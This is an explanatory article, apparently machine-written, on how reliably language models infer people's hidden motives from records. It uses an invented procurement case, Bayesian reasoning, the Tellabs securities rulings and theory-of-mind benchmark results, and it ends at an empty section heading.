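# How reliably language models infer people's hidden motives from records

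## What it means to infer a motive from a record

Inferring a motive from a record means working out why someone acted from the documents that their conduct left behind. A record can be an email, a company filing, a witness statement or a whole case file. Judges, auditors and historians have always done this, and in recent years people have also begun to use language models for it. These models can produce a fluent opinion on almost any document, but it is hard to establish whether the opinion is right because nobody can observe a motive. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995), a review of how people explain one another's behaviour, puts motive and intention among the things that observers can only infer from words and deeds.

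### The purchasing officer's file

An invented file containing only the following facts illustrates the difficulty. A purchasing officer at a city council has several bids for a cleaning contract, the lowest at 100,000 euros. The officer awards the contract at 108,000 euros to a firm the officer knows belongs to a cousin, then emails a colleague to "keep this simple" when dealing with the paperwork.

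*Intent* is what a person aimed to bring about by an act, and *motive* is the reason the person had for the act or the aim. The officer presumably intended to give that firm the contract, unless the officer misread the bid sheet. The motive is harder to infer because the file is consistent with several. The officer may have wanted to enrich a relative, or expected a share of the money later. The officer may also have known through the family that the cousin's cleaners turn up on time, and remembered that the cheapest bidder's did not. For the email, even the intent is unclear. "Keep this simple" could be an instruction to leave the family tie out of the memo, or a request for a shorter memo.

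Some legal writers treat motive as a kind of intent. *The Unity of Motive* (Guver, 2024) discusses a 1913 account by the jurist John Salmond, who divided intention into immediate intent, which corresponds to the criminal act, and ulterior intent, which goes beyond the act and is the reason for doing it. For Salmond, "ulterior intent" was just the legal name for motive. On this view, a motive is part of a chain of means and ends. An official might award a contract so that a cousin earns money, and want the cousin to earn money so that the cousin can repay a loan. Because the chain has no obvious end, two careful readers can name different motives and both be right, which makes it hard to mark a machine's answer as correct or incorrect.

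Legal scholars also dispute how much motive matters to criminal liability. Kaufman (2003), in *Motive, Intention, and Morality in the Criminal Law*, defends the orthodox doctrine that motive is irrelevant to liability unless the definition of the crime includes it, as with hate crimes, or a defence such as duress depends on it. Binder (2002), in *The Rhetoric of Motive and Intent*, argues that this doctrine is either false or empty. It is false if motives are desires, because modern criminal codes define some offences and defences by what the person desired, and empty if "motive" just means whichever mental states the codes leave out. On either view, a court may need to know what the officer was trying to do but not why, so a model could answer the court's question correctly and still be wrong about the officer's reasons.

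*Bad faith* means acting with a dishonest purpose while keeping up an honest appearance. The person must know that their outward story is false. If the officer sincerely but wrongly believes that the cousin runs the best cleaning firm in town, there is no bad faith, even though the council still loses 8,000 euros and should probably take the officer off purchasing. The officer might well write the same memo whether sincere or dishonest.

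A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a person's private gain could influence how they carry out a duty. It can exist without any wrongdoing. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines it for public officials in its guidelines (OECD, 2003) by private interests that "could improperly influence" their official duties, so the interest need not have influenced anything. In later slides, the OECD (2026) distinguishes an actual conflict, where the private interest clashes with the duty now, from a potential one, which could arise in a future role or decision, and a perceived one, which a reasonable observer could suspect even though none exists. The purchasing officer's conflict is actual. If the cousin had sold the firm a month earlier without telling anyone, the conflict would be only perceived. According to another OECD presentation, a conflict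 of interest is not corruption but a risk to integrity that needs open handling, partly for the official's own protection.

Facts outside the officer's mind can settle only one of these questions about the file, which is whether there was a conflict of interest. A civil registry shows the kinship, a company register shows who owns the firm, and the signature on the award shows who decided. The other answers depend on what the officer was thinking, which no register records. Courts seldom have direct evidence of intent either, and ordinarily infer it from the circumstances.

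Many people would still like a machine to attempt the harder questions. Auditors have to consider whether an odd ledger entry is an error or a fraud, and they have far more correspondence than they can read. Compliance teams in banks and large companies screen staff messages for bribery, collusion and insider dealing. Benefit agencies must decide whether a claimant who reported too little income made a mistake or lied, because a lie may lead to prosecution and not just repayment. More recently, builders of AI agents, programs in which a language model acts on a user's behalf, have needed the same ability. An agent that reads its user's mail has to judge what a stranger sending an invoice, offer or request is after before it pays or replies. How much these users need to infer differs. An auditor can often stop at the conflict and pass the file to a colleague, but an agency that means to accuse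 someone of fraud has to establish intent.

### Where the right answers come from

To measure how often a model infers motives correctly, a researcher needs *ground truth*, an independently established answer to score the model's inference against.

An experimenter can know a motive for certain by assigning it, either by writing a story in which the officer takes a bribe or by telling half of a group of volunteers to deceive the other half. But this makes the cases less realistic. A character in a story has only the motives the author had in mind, and authors plant clues because they want the story to have a solution. Volunteers who lie on instruction are doing what the researcher asked, and usually lose little if someone catches them.

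Courts and confessions provide answers about real people who had something to lose, but only in cases that somebody noticed, investigated and proved. Careful offenders rarely appear in such a collection, or are wrongly counted as innocent because nobody charged them. Some defendants confess or settle because fighting on would be worse for them. A verdict also answers only the legal question, which under the doctrine Kaufman defends often leaves out motive. Famous cases pose a further problem with language models, because a model may have seen the outcome in training.

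The cheapest way to make an answer key is to have several raters read the file, ask each why they think the officer did it, and use the majority view. A high score then means that the model agrees with the raters, which is a fair goal if the purpose is to imitate them. But the raters can't observe the officer's motive any more directly than the model can, and people are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from honest statements, which sounds like a simpler task.

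### Scoring the readings

Suppose a researcher knows the officer's true motive in each of ten purchasing files. In four of them, the officer set out to cheat the council. A model gives every file a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the researcher flags each file that scores 50 or more.

| File | Truth | Suspicion score | Flag at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | guilty | 92 | yes |
| B | innocent | 81 | yes |
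| C | guilty | 77 | yes |
| D | guilty | 64 | yes |
| E | innocent | 58 | yes |
| F | innocent | 45 | no |
| G | guilty | 39 | no |
| H | innocent | 30 | no |
| I | innocent | 22 | no |
| J | innocent | 10 | no |

*Sensitivity* is the share of guilty cases that the model flags, here three of four, or 75%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags, here two of six, or 33%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are guilty, here three of five, or 60%. The officer in file B cares a great deal about the false-positive rate. The investigator who has to open all five flagged files cares about precision, which depends on the mix of cases as well as the model's skill. If only four files in a thousand were guilty, the same model would flag about three guilty files and 332 innocent ones.

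Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is 70% in this example. That is only 10 percentage points above the 60% that a model would score by never flagging anyone.

All of these figures depend on the cut-off. If the researcher raises it from 50 to 70, only files A, B and C remain flagged. Sensitivity falls to 50%, the false-positive rate falls to 17%, and precision rises to 67%, although the model has not changed. Researchers therefore often report *ROC-AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen guilty case has a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Four guilty and six innocent files make 24 pairs, and the guilty file has the higher score in 19 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 19/24, or about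 0.79. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to use one, because an agency cannot work out from 0.79 how many innocent people the model would accuse.

### How people misread motives

Human readers' errors matter because they are the natural comparison for a model and often write the answers it is scored against. Psychologists have studied these errors for more than half a century.

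The best-known error is to explain an act by the person's character when the situation already explains it. Gilbert and Malone call this the correspondence bias. In theory, an observer who sees one plausible cause of an act should be less confident in another, which the psychologist Harold Kelley named the discounting principle. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris set out to confirm that people reason this way. They showed students essays for or against Fidel Castro. They told some readers that the essayist had chosen the side freely, and others that a debate coach had assigned it. As expected, readers drew strong conclusions about the attitudes of essayists who had chosen freely. They also drew conclusions in the same direction, though much weaker, about essayists who had been assigned a side. Gilbert and Malone recount that dozens of replications and extensions followed over the next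 decade. In 1977 Lee Ross gave the tendency its more famous name, the fundamental attribution error.

Is it an error, though? Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, argue that psychologists have held people to the wrong standard. Full discounting makes sense only if the situation *forces* the act, and situations rarely do. In a 1980 study that they cite, fewer than 70% of students complied when an experimenter instructed them to write in favour of a controversial school policy. If some people refuse, those who comply differ a little from those who do not, and an assigned essay remains weak evidence of what its writer thinks. Their model puts this in one line:

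log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

Here *a* is the probability that the person acts, *s* is the push from the situation and *d* is the push from the person's own disposition. Their example is a museum with a donation jar. When nobody is watching, *s* is 0, and a generous visitor with *d* = 1 donates 73% of the time, while a stingy one with *d* = −1 donates 27% of the time. If a stern attendant stands beside the jar, *s* rises to 1.5, and the formula gives 92% for the generous visitor and 62% for the stingy one. A donation is therefore 2.7 times as likely to come from the generous visitor as from the stingy one when nobody is watching, and 1.5 times as likely when the attendant is there. A sensible observer still leans toward generosity in the second case, but less strongly, which is the pattern Jones and Harris found. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick had already repeated the Castro experiment in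 1995 and asked readers to estimate how likely an instructed student was to comply. The readers' conclusions about the essayists were consistent with their own estimates.

This defence seems right, but it shows only that people's logic is sound. Someone who underestimates the pressure of a situation can still reason logically to the wrong view of a person's character. In the purchasing case, we would need to know how often officers with no relative among the bidders pass over the lowest bid. If they often do so because of quality or past trouble, the award reveals little about this officer. The file does not contain that number, and a reader who doesn't think to ask for it is likely to assume the motive was greed.

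When a record doesn't state a motive, people tend to assume self-interest. In 1998 Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported that people overestimate how much self-interest drives others. In one of their studies, according to the newsletter Experimental History, the share of participants willing to donate blood was 63% without payment and 73% for $15, but participants guessed that only 32% of their peers would donate unpaid. Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated two of the studies with about 800 people in the United States and about 800 in Britain. Participants again overestimated the effect of payment on blood donation, by 0.59 standard deviations in the United States and 0.57 in Britain. They overestimated the effect of being a smoker on a person's views about smoking policy by even more (0.75 and 0.84). The blood study compared participants' guesses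 with what people said they would do, not with what they did. People may overstate their willingness to donate, so some of the apparent cynicism could be accurate. The smoking result is harder to explain this way.

A related error is called *naive cynicism*. In *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment*, Kruger and Gilovich (1999) asked married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide up responsibility for good and bad joint outcomes, and to predict how the others would divide it. Participants expected the others' answers to be more self-serving than they were on average. So a reader who correctly identifies someone's interest in an outcome is still prone to overestimate how much it affected that person's judgment.

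People differ considerably in *hostile attribution bias*, the tendency to read harmful intent into ambiguous acts. *Children's Defensive Mindset* (Dodge, 2024) describes the doctoral study, published in 1980, that did much to establish it. Boys aged 7 to 12, half of them chronically aggressive according to teachers and classmates, imagined a peer spilling milk on their lap or touching them from behind, and explained why the peer had done it. The aggressive boys gave a hostile explanation 25% of the time and the others 17% of the time. Boys said they would retaliate in 60% of the cases where they saw hostility and 26% of the cases where they saw an accident. Dodge counts more than 400 studies that have since replicated the findings, and a separate meta-analysis found a moderate effect in adults.

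The gap between 25% and 17% is smaller than the name of the bias may suggest, and most of the aggressive boys' readings were benign. Dodge adds that aggressive children are better than most at detecting real hostility, but have trouble recognising, and believing, that someone meant no harm. They combine high sensitivity with a high false-positive rate, so they would look like excellent judges of intent on a test made up only of guilty cases. If a panel labelling ambiguous emails included a few adults of this type, it would label more messages like "keep this simple" as cover-ups, and a model that read the same emails charitably would lose marks.

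## What a record can prove about a motive in principle

Even a reader with none of these biases could not read the officer's motive straight off the file. The most such a reader could do is work out how probable each motive is, given what the file contains. The rule for doing this is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds of corruption after reading = odds of corruption before reading × likelihood ratio

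The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that a corrupt officer would leave a file like this one, divided by the probability that an honest officer would. The odds before reading the file come from the *base rate*, the share of a population that has the trait in question, which here is the share of awards that are corrupt.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one award in 50 is corrupt and that a corrupt award is 20 times as likely as an honest one to produce a file like this. Before considering the file, the odds of corruption are 1 to 49. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 49, which is a probability of 20/69, or about 29%. The officer is therefore probably honest, even though the file looks damning.

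If the council were in a small town, where honest officers often buy from firms they know, the likelihood ratio might drop to 4. The odds would then be 4 to 49, and the probability of corruption would be about 8%.

Of 1,000 awards, 20 are corrupt, and if 60% of those leave a file like this, corrupt awards produce 12 such files. If 3% of the 980 honest awards also leave one, they produce about 29. In the small town the share might be 15%, so honest awards would produce 147 such files, while corrupt awards would still produce 12. The officer did the same thing in both places, but innocent people normally behave differently in the two, and the file doesn't show that difference.

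An agency that wanted to be 95% sure before accusing anyone would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 931 at this base rate. Family ties and a curt email are very unlikely to reach that ratio. A payment from the cousin into the officer's bank account might, because honest officers almost never receive one.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for separate details (5 for the family tie, 2 for the higher price, 2 for the email) is valid only if the details are independent of each other among corrupt officers and among honest ones. Officers who buy from relatives for innocent reasons may also tend to pay a little more, because they trust the firm, and to keep the paperwork short, because the situation embarrasses them. In that case the three details are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

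### Working backwards from actions to goals

Nobody has counted how many honest purchasing officers write "keep this simple", so a reader has to estimate the likelihoods some other way. People seem to do it by imagining what a sensible person with a given goal would do in the same position. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Planning goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. *Inverse planning* goes from the actions back to the goal:

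P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how probable each goal was before anyone acted. The term before it rests on the assumption that people are roughly rational, so they usually, but not always, take the action that serves their goal best. In the model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where value is how well the action serves the goal and β is how reliably the person picks the best action. The person acts at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is high.

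Baker and colleagues tried this on 16 participants, who watched dots move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals each dot was heading for. Some mazes had a gap in the middle wall. When a dot went around the wall despite the gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for a goal that it could have reached more directly through the gap. The model's predictions followed their ratings closely, especially when the model allowed a dot to change its goal on the way. The same reasoning applies to the purchasing officer, who could have saved money more directly by accepting the lowest bid but didn't.

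The experiment shows how people reason, but not that they can identify real motives this way. The participants knew that there were three possible goals and could see all of them, as well as every obstacle, whereas the reader of a case file has no complete list of possible motives or obstacles.

How much an action reveals also depends heavily on β. Take a stripped-down version of the purchasing file with two bids and two possible goals, saving the council money and enriching the cousin. To an officer who wants to save money, the cousin's firm is worth 8 less than the cheapest bidder (in thousands of euros). To an officer who wants to enrich the cousin, suppose it is worth 8 more. The likelihood ratio is then exp(8β). With the same base rate of one in 50, the results are:

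| β | Chance that a money-saving officer picks the cousin's firm | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the goal was to enrich the cousin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 2.2 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 55 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 2,981 | 98% |

A single contract award can lead a reader to nearly dismiss a hidden motive or to be nearly certain of one, depending on how rational the reader assumes purchasing officers are. A perfectly rational officer doesn't overpay by accident, so a reader who assumes officers are perfectly rational must conclude that every overpayment had a purpose.

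The 98% also assumes that the short list of goals is complete. Suppose that a tenth of honest officers care mostly about reliable cleaners, and value the cousin's firm as highly as a corrupt officer would. With β still at 1, the likelihood ratio falls from 2,981 to about 10, and the probability of corruption falls from 98% to 17%.

### Wanting the wrong thing or choosing badly

The parameter β treats mistakes as random noise, but people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can learn without knowing in advance how a person is irrational. They split a person into two hidden parts. The *reward function*, R, is what the person wants, and the *planner*, p, turns those wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. Any pair with p(R) = π, where π is the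 person's behaviour, fits the evidence.

They even allow the observer to know π completely, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. It doesn't help. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. Applied to the purchasing officer, all of these pairs end with the cousin's firm getting the contract:

| What the officer wants | How the officer pursues it |
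|---|---|
| To enrich the cousin | Competently |
| To get good value for the council | Badly, by trusting familiar names too much |
| To do exactly what the officer did | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that no want affects |
| To avoid exactly what the officer did | Perversely, by always choosing the worst option |

The bottom three rows are versions of pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any behaviour. These pairs are absurd, and the natural response is that a sensible observer would reject them for something simpler.

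Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an explanation on which a person wants exactly what they do is about as simple as an explanation can be. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward function. Any such program has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and a few more lines are enough to specify that this behaviour is exactly what the person wants. A realistic account needs many more lines, because it has to state how strongly each bias operates and when. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

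Preferring the simpler account also doesn't help to distinguish any realistic account of a person's motives from its exact opposite. Reversing both the person's wants and the planner that turns them into actions leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer. An account in which an officer wants the council to prosper and is fairly good at the job is therefore about as simple as one in which the officer wants to ruin it and keeps failing.

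Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest available if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue only informally that realistic accounts are more complicated, and they call this a conjecture.

People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, which would be strange if nothing narrowed the options. This is the main reply to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and they make it themselves. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as a reasonable mistake, which nobody could derive from watching behaviour alone. These assumptions rule out the bottom three rows of the table, but they are not universal. The paper cites a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

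This reply is convincing against the absurd cases, but it doesn't rule out the top two rows. Greed and poor judgment are both ordinary, and the benefit agency has to choose between them when it tells a lie from a mistake. More records can help once the reader has made some assumptions. If the officer also overpays familiar firms that employ no relatives, bad judgment becomes more plausible. But the officer might be favouring friends as well as family, and a reader who suspects that will see a pattern of corruption in the same awards. Any claim about a motive therefore includes a claim about the person's competence, and a reader should have to state both.

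### How rational models take people to be

Language models have presumably learned many of these shared assumptions, since people often explain one another's conduct in writing. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) tested which view of people the models of that time had learned.

In one experiment, models predicted which of two gambles a person would take, for example a sure $5 or a 50% chance of $10. The researchers had records of real choices on 9,831 such problems. A strictly rational gambler in this setting picks the option with the higher *expected value*, the sum of each payoff times its probability. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, where 1 is perfect agreement. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the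 rule and only 0.61 with people's choices. When the researchers had GPT-4o predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the humans had chosen.

The tendency depended on the models reasoning before they answered. When GPT-4o answered immediately, the correlation between its answers and the expected-value rule dropped to 0.28. GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers were consistent with it sometimes ignoring the probabilities.

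A separate experiment tested something closer to reading motives. Models saw 47 choices among bundles of sweets and judged how strongly each choice showed that the person liked a particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over two others, for instance, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated at 0.97 with a ranking by human participants. For choices among electric shocks, where the reasoning is harder, the correlation was 0.87.

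Liu and colleagues point out that people also assume others are rational when interpreting their choices, so the models had learned how people interpret each other's behavior rather than how people behave. The 0.97 measures only agreement with human readers, since nobody in that experiment knew what the choosers really liked. A ranking also doesn't show how confident a model would be about any one person. But if a model does apply an inflated β to a real case file, it would probably mistake carelessness for a plan, as the table of purchasing awards above shows.

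GPT-4o is an old model, and later research has mostly measured how rationally models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that, across several model families, models that reason before answering choose more rationally than those that don't. Bini and Jin (2026) found that as models become larger and more advanced, their answers to questions about preference look more human, while their answers to questions about belief are often rational. According to *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models still give too much weight to small probabilities when they read a description of a lottery, as people do. A model with any of these habits could still predict that other people choose quite differently.

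The closest thing to a repeat is a study described in Priyadarshini's article for the news site Digital Trends, *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*. The study found that the models overestimated how rationally people behave in strategic situations. A second-hand summary is weak evidence, so it is reasonable to suspect that the models of late 2026 assume people are rational, but this is not established.

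### How courts compare guilty and innocent readings

Judges have to decide cases without solving these problems, and American securities law gives them an unusually explicit method for doing so. To sue a company for fraud, US shareholders must show that the defendant acted with *scienter*, an intention "to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". A 1995 statute added that their complaint must state facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter before they can demand any internal documents, but Congress didn't define "strong".

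The Supreme Court did so in 2007, in a case about Tellabs, a maker of fibre-optic equipment. Shareholders alleged that its chief executive, Richard Notebaert, kept telling investors that demand was strong when he knew it was collapsing. An appeals court had let the suit proceed because a reasonable person *could* infer intent from the alleged facts. Ginsburg (2007), writing for the majority in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.*, rejected that standard as too weak. The inference of fraudulent intent must be "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference" of innocent intent. A judge must therefore think of innocent explanations and weigh them, the step that proved decisive in the small-town version of the purchasing file. A model that reports only that a file is "consistent with" corruption is applying the weaker standard that the Court rejected.

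Tellabs argued that Notebaert had no financial motive, since the shareholders didn't allege that he had sold any stock. The majority replied, in an opinion that FindLaw reproduces, that personal gain can weigh heavily in favour of scienter but that its absence doesn't end the case, because judges must consider the allegations together. It added that omissions and ambiguities count against the accuser.

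Justice Antonin Scalia thought the test was too generous and would have required guilt to be more plausible than innocence. If someone steals a jade falcon from a room that only A and B could enter, he wrote, nobody would say there was a "strong inference" that B did it. Ginsburg answered that the falcon's owner would find the inference about B strong enough to justify further investigation. Both seem right, but about different decisions, because an even chance that someone is guilty is enough to justify investigating them but not punishing them.

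The Court attached no numbers to its test, and adding some shows that the test is less clear than it looks. Suppose there is a 29% chance that the purchasing officer is corrupt, a 28% chance that the officer wanted reliable cleaners, a 23% chance that the choice was habit and a 20% chance that the officer misread the bid sheet. Corruption is then at least as likely as any single innocent explanation, although the officer is probably innocent. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with Scalia on this point, compared scienter with its absence, which groups all the innocent explanations together. The file easily fails that comparison. Anyone who asks a model for the "most likely motive" faces the same choice between comparisons, and may get the answer "corruption" even though its probability is only 29%.

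The case then went back to the appeals court, where Posner (2008) applied the test in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc*. The critical question for him was how likely it was that the false statements were careless mistakes by managers given bad information from below. He found this "exceedingly unlikely". One of the two products at issue brought in more than half of the company's sales, and its largest customer had just halved its orders. The other was supposedly "available", but Tellabs shipped none during the period.

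Posner's treatment of a channel-stuffing allegation shows how circumstantial proof of intent works. Channel stuffing means shipping distributors more goods than the seller expects them to sell. A company may do it innocently, to push distributors into working harder, or fraudulently, to record revenue from goods that will come back. The shipments look the same either way, but customers returned so many units that Tellabs had to lease extra storage space. Posner took the returns as evidence that the company meant to hide weak demand. In Bayesian terms, the returns have a much higher likelihood ratio for fraud than the shipments alone.

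He also rejected the argument that nobody at Tellabs could have had a motive because nobody profited. That argument confuses the benefit a person expected with the benefit they got. Notebaert may have hoped that sales would recover before anyone noticed. A reader who knows the outcome can easily make the same mistake and take the lack of profit as proof that there was no scheme.

Posner was more cautious about attributing intent to companies. A clerk might accidentally overstate earnings, and executives might then announce the figure, believing it was correct. A model that reads only the false announcement cannot distinguish this from fraud, and may need the internal messages to find out whether anyone knew the figure was wrong.

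*Tellabs 7th Circuit Redux* (The D&O Diary, 2008) reported that the appeals court again reversed the dismissal. The ruling allowed the suit to continue but did not establish that Notebaert had meant to deceive anyone. At trial, the shareholders would still have had to prove that intent by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it was more likely than not. A researcher who used such rulings as ground truth for intent would label people deceivers because a judge had found the accusation strong enough to pursue.

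## Theory-of-mind tests and what they show about reading motives

Psychologists have long used short stories to test *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The writer of each story decides what its characters know and want. Researchers have recently given many of the same stories to language models, and have written new ones to test the models.

### The false-belief and faux pas tasks

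A *false-belief task* checks whether a reader can keep a character's belief apart from the facts. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to her own box. The reader must say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble. A reader who just reports where the marble is will answer "the box".

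A *faux pas task* describes an unintended insult. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Jill, who has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her best friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The reader has to say whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is that she didn't. This task is closer to the purchasing officer's file than Sally's marble is, because whether Lisa meant to insult Jill depends on what she knew.

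### High scores and altered stories

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave false-belief stories to several language models and concluded that the best of them performed about as well as nine-year-old children. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam can't see inside the bag and reads the label. When GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, it gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

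In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that Sam no longer had reason to expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 97% when a trusted friend had already told Sam about the popcorn. Even when Sam had filled the bag and written the label, the probability was 87%.

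Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the successes. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions correctly but fails at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers, and an average score of 99% would hide this. An accident in the same study supports his argument. One extra space in the transparent-bag story changed how GPT-3.5 preferred to end another sentence about what Sam loves eating, from popcorn to chocolate.

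Later that year, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested 15 models on six sets of questions. The best model reached 96% accuracy on one set, but on faux pas stories even the best model did worse than always giving the most common answer. Accuracy also fell on stories with alterations like Ullman's. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models relied on shallow shortcuts.

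Two later findings complicate this conclusion. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) found that models often failed the transparent-bag story because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. Spelling out such implications removes many of the errors, according to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories to 757 people, and they too failed on half of the alterations.

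So the altered stories don't show that the models had no grasp of belief. But whether a model lacks theory of mind or common sense wouldn't matter much to an auditor. If a model doesn't infer that an officer copied into an email could have read it, the model will be wrong about what the officer knew.

### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas questions

Strachan and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of that period, with 1,907 human participants across all their experiments. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, a set of standard tests 15 times each, and added new items that the models couldn't have seen in training. All three models were nearly perfect on the ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 scored higher than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining characters' odd behaviour, but clearly lower on the faux pas test. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise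 the weakest model, had an almost perfect score on that test, higher than people's.

GPT-4 understood that Jill would feel hurt. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't provide enough information. The GPT models gave 349 answers to such questions, and only two were that the speaker knew.

GPT-4 might have failed to infer what Lisa knew, failed to decide between the possibilities, or reached a conclusion without committing to it. To find out, the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered correctly every time, so it could make the inference but had not committed to it in its earlier answers.

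LLaMA2-70B could have succeeded by always assuming that the speaker was ignorant, since every story in the test contains a faux pas and this assumption earns full marks. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's words suggested ignorance, knowledge, or neither. GPT-4's answers changed with the evidence, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B answered in much the same way whether the speaker seemed to know or the story gave no indication.

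The new stories also provide something like a false-positive rate. In the neutral versions, where nobody had said anything offensive, GPT-4 still reported an offensive remark 15% of the time, compared with 19% for people and 71% for GPT-3.5. LLaMA2-70B, which had looked better than people at social judgment, reported one every time.

GPT-4's "failure" seems partly useful for judging real people. Jill's story doesn't state what Lisa knew, and a benefit agency deciding whether to accuse a claimant should want to know if the file is inconclusive. But GPT-4 was also too cautious when the evidence was good. In the versions suggesting that the person knew, it declined to choose in 17 of 90 answers, compared with none of the 298 human answers.

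### Newer scores on intention

By 2026 the best models did better than people on many stories of this type. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CoMMET*, had a model generate stories based on a set of tests for children, which human experts then corrected. The stories cover desires, emotions and intentions as well as beliefs, and some ask how much blame a character deserves for harm done by mistake or on purpose. A story counts as correct only if the reader answers every question about it correctly. These are the results for the 399 stories that readers can solve from the text alone, without pictures:

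| Reader | All stories | Intention | Moral blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 76% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 67% | 49% |
| People | 76% | 67% | 67% |

The stories came from a prompt for puzzles suitable for second-grade children, so the human score of 76% probably reflects careless or incomplete answers more than difficulty understanding the stories. The scores for intention are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests there were only 21 such stories, each worth almost five percentage points.

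A much larger test, *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026), seems to contradict these results. It combines 49 existing datasets into 12,909 multiple-choice questions about what a speaker or writer intends. All 20 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, scored below 60%. On a hard set of 470 questions, all scored below 25%, and 17 scored below the 15.2% expected from random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 21.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 16.6% and GPT-5.4 11.7%. Yin and colleagues put human performance at 81.1%.

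These figures are less alarming than they look. The hard set consists of questions that every open-source model had already failed, so those models were bound to score low. This selection also tends to pick up questions with wrong or ambiguous labels, because a model that understands the text will fail those too. Nobody measured how well people do on the hard set, so the human figure is an estimate based on human scores and annotator agreement rates in the original datasets.

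"Intent" in this test also means something different from what it means in the purchasing officer's case. Of the 49 datasets, 28 come from daily life or smart assistants, and many contain requests, such as booking a flight or asking about a bank account, from speakers who want to be understood. The difficulty is often in picking the same label as the annotator from as many as ten options.

Yin and colleagues' training experiment supports this reading. After they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on similar questions, its score on the full set rose from 38% to 71%. Its gains on new domains were often small, although they describe the training as generalising well to them. On the emotional-support dataset, the model improved by an average of 47.5 points across the full and hard sets when its training included examples from that dataset. Without those examples, it improved by 1 point on the full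 set and 2.5 on the hard set. The model seems to have learned mostly how each dataset's annotators assign labels.

Two of the datasets deal with hidden purposes by asking about the intentions behind propaganda and disinformation. They make up the news category, where even the trained model scored below 15% on the hard set. This score is more relevant to motives than the overall score, although the hard set's problems affect it too.

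### Predicting people and adapting to them

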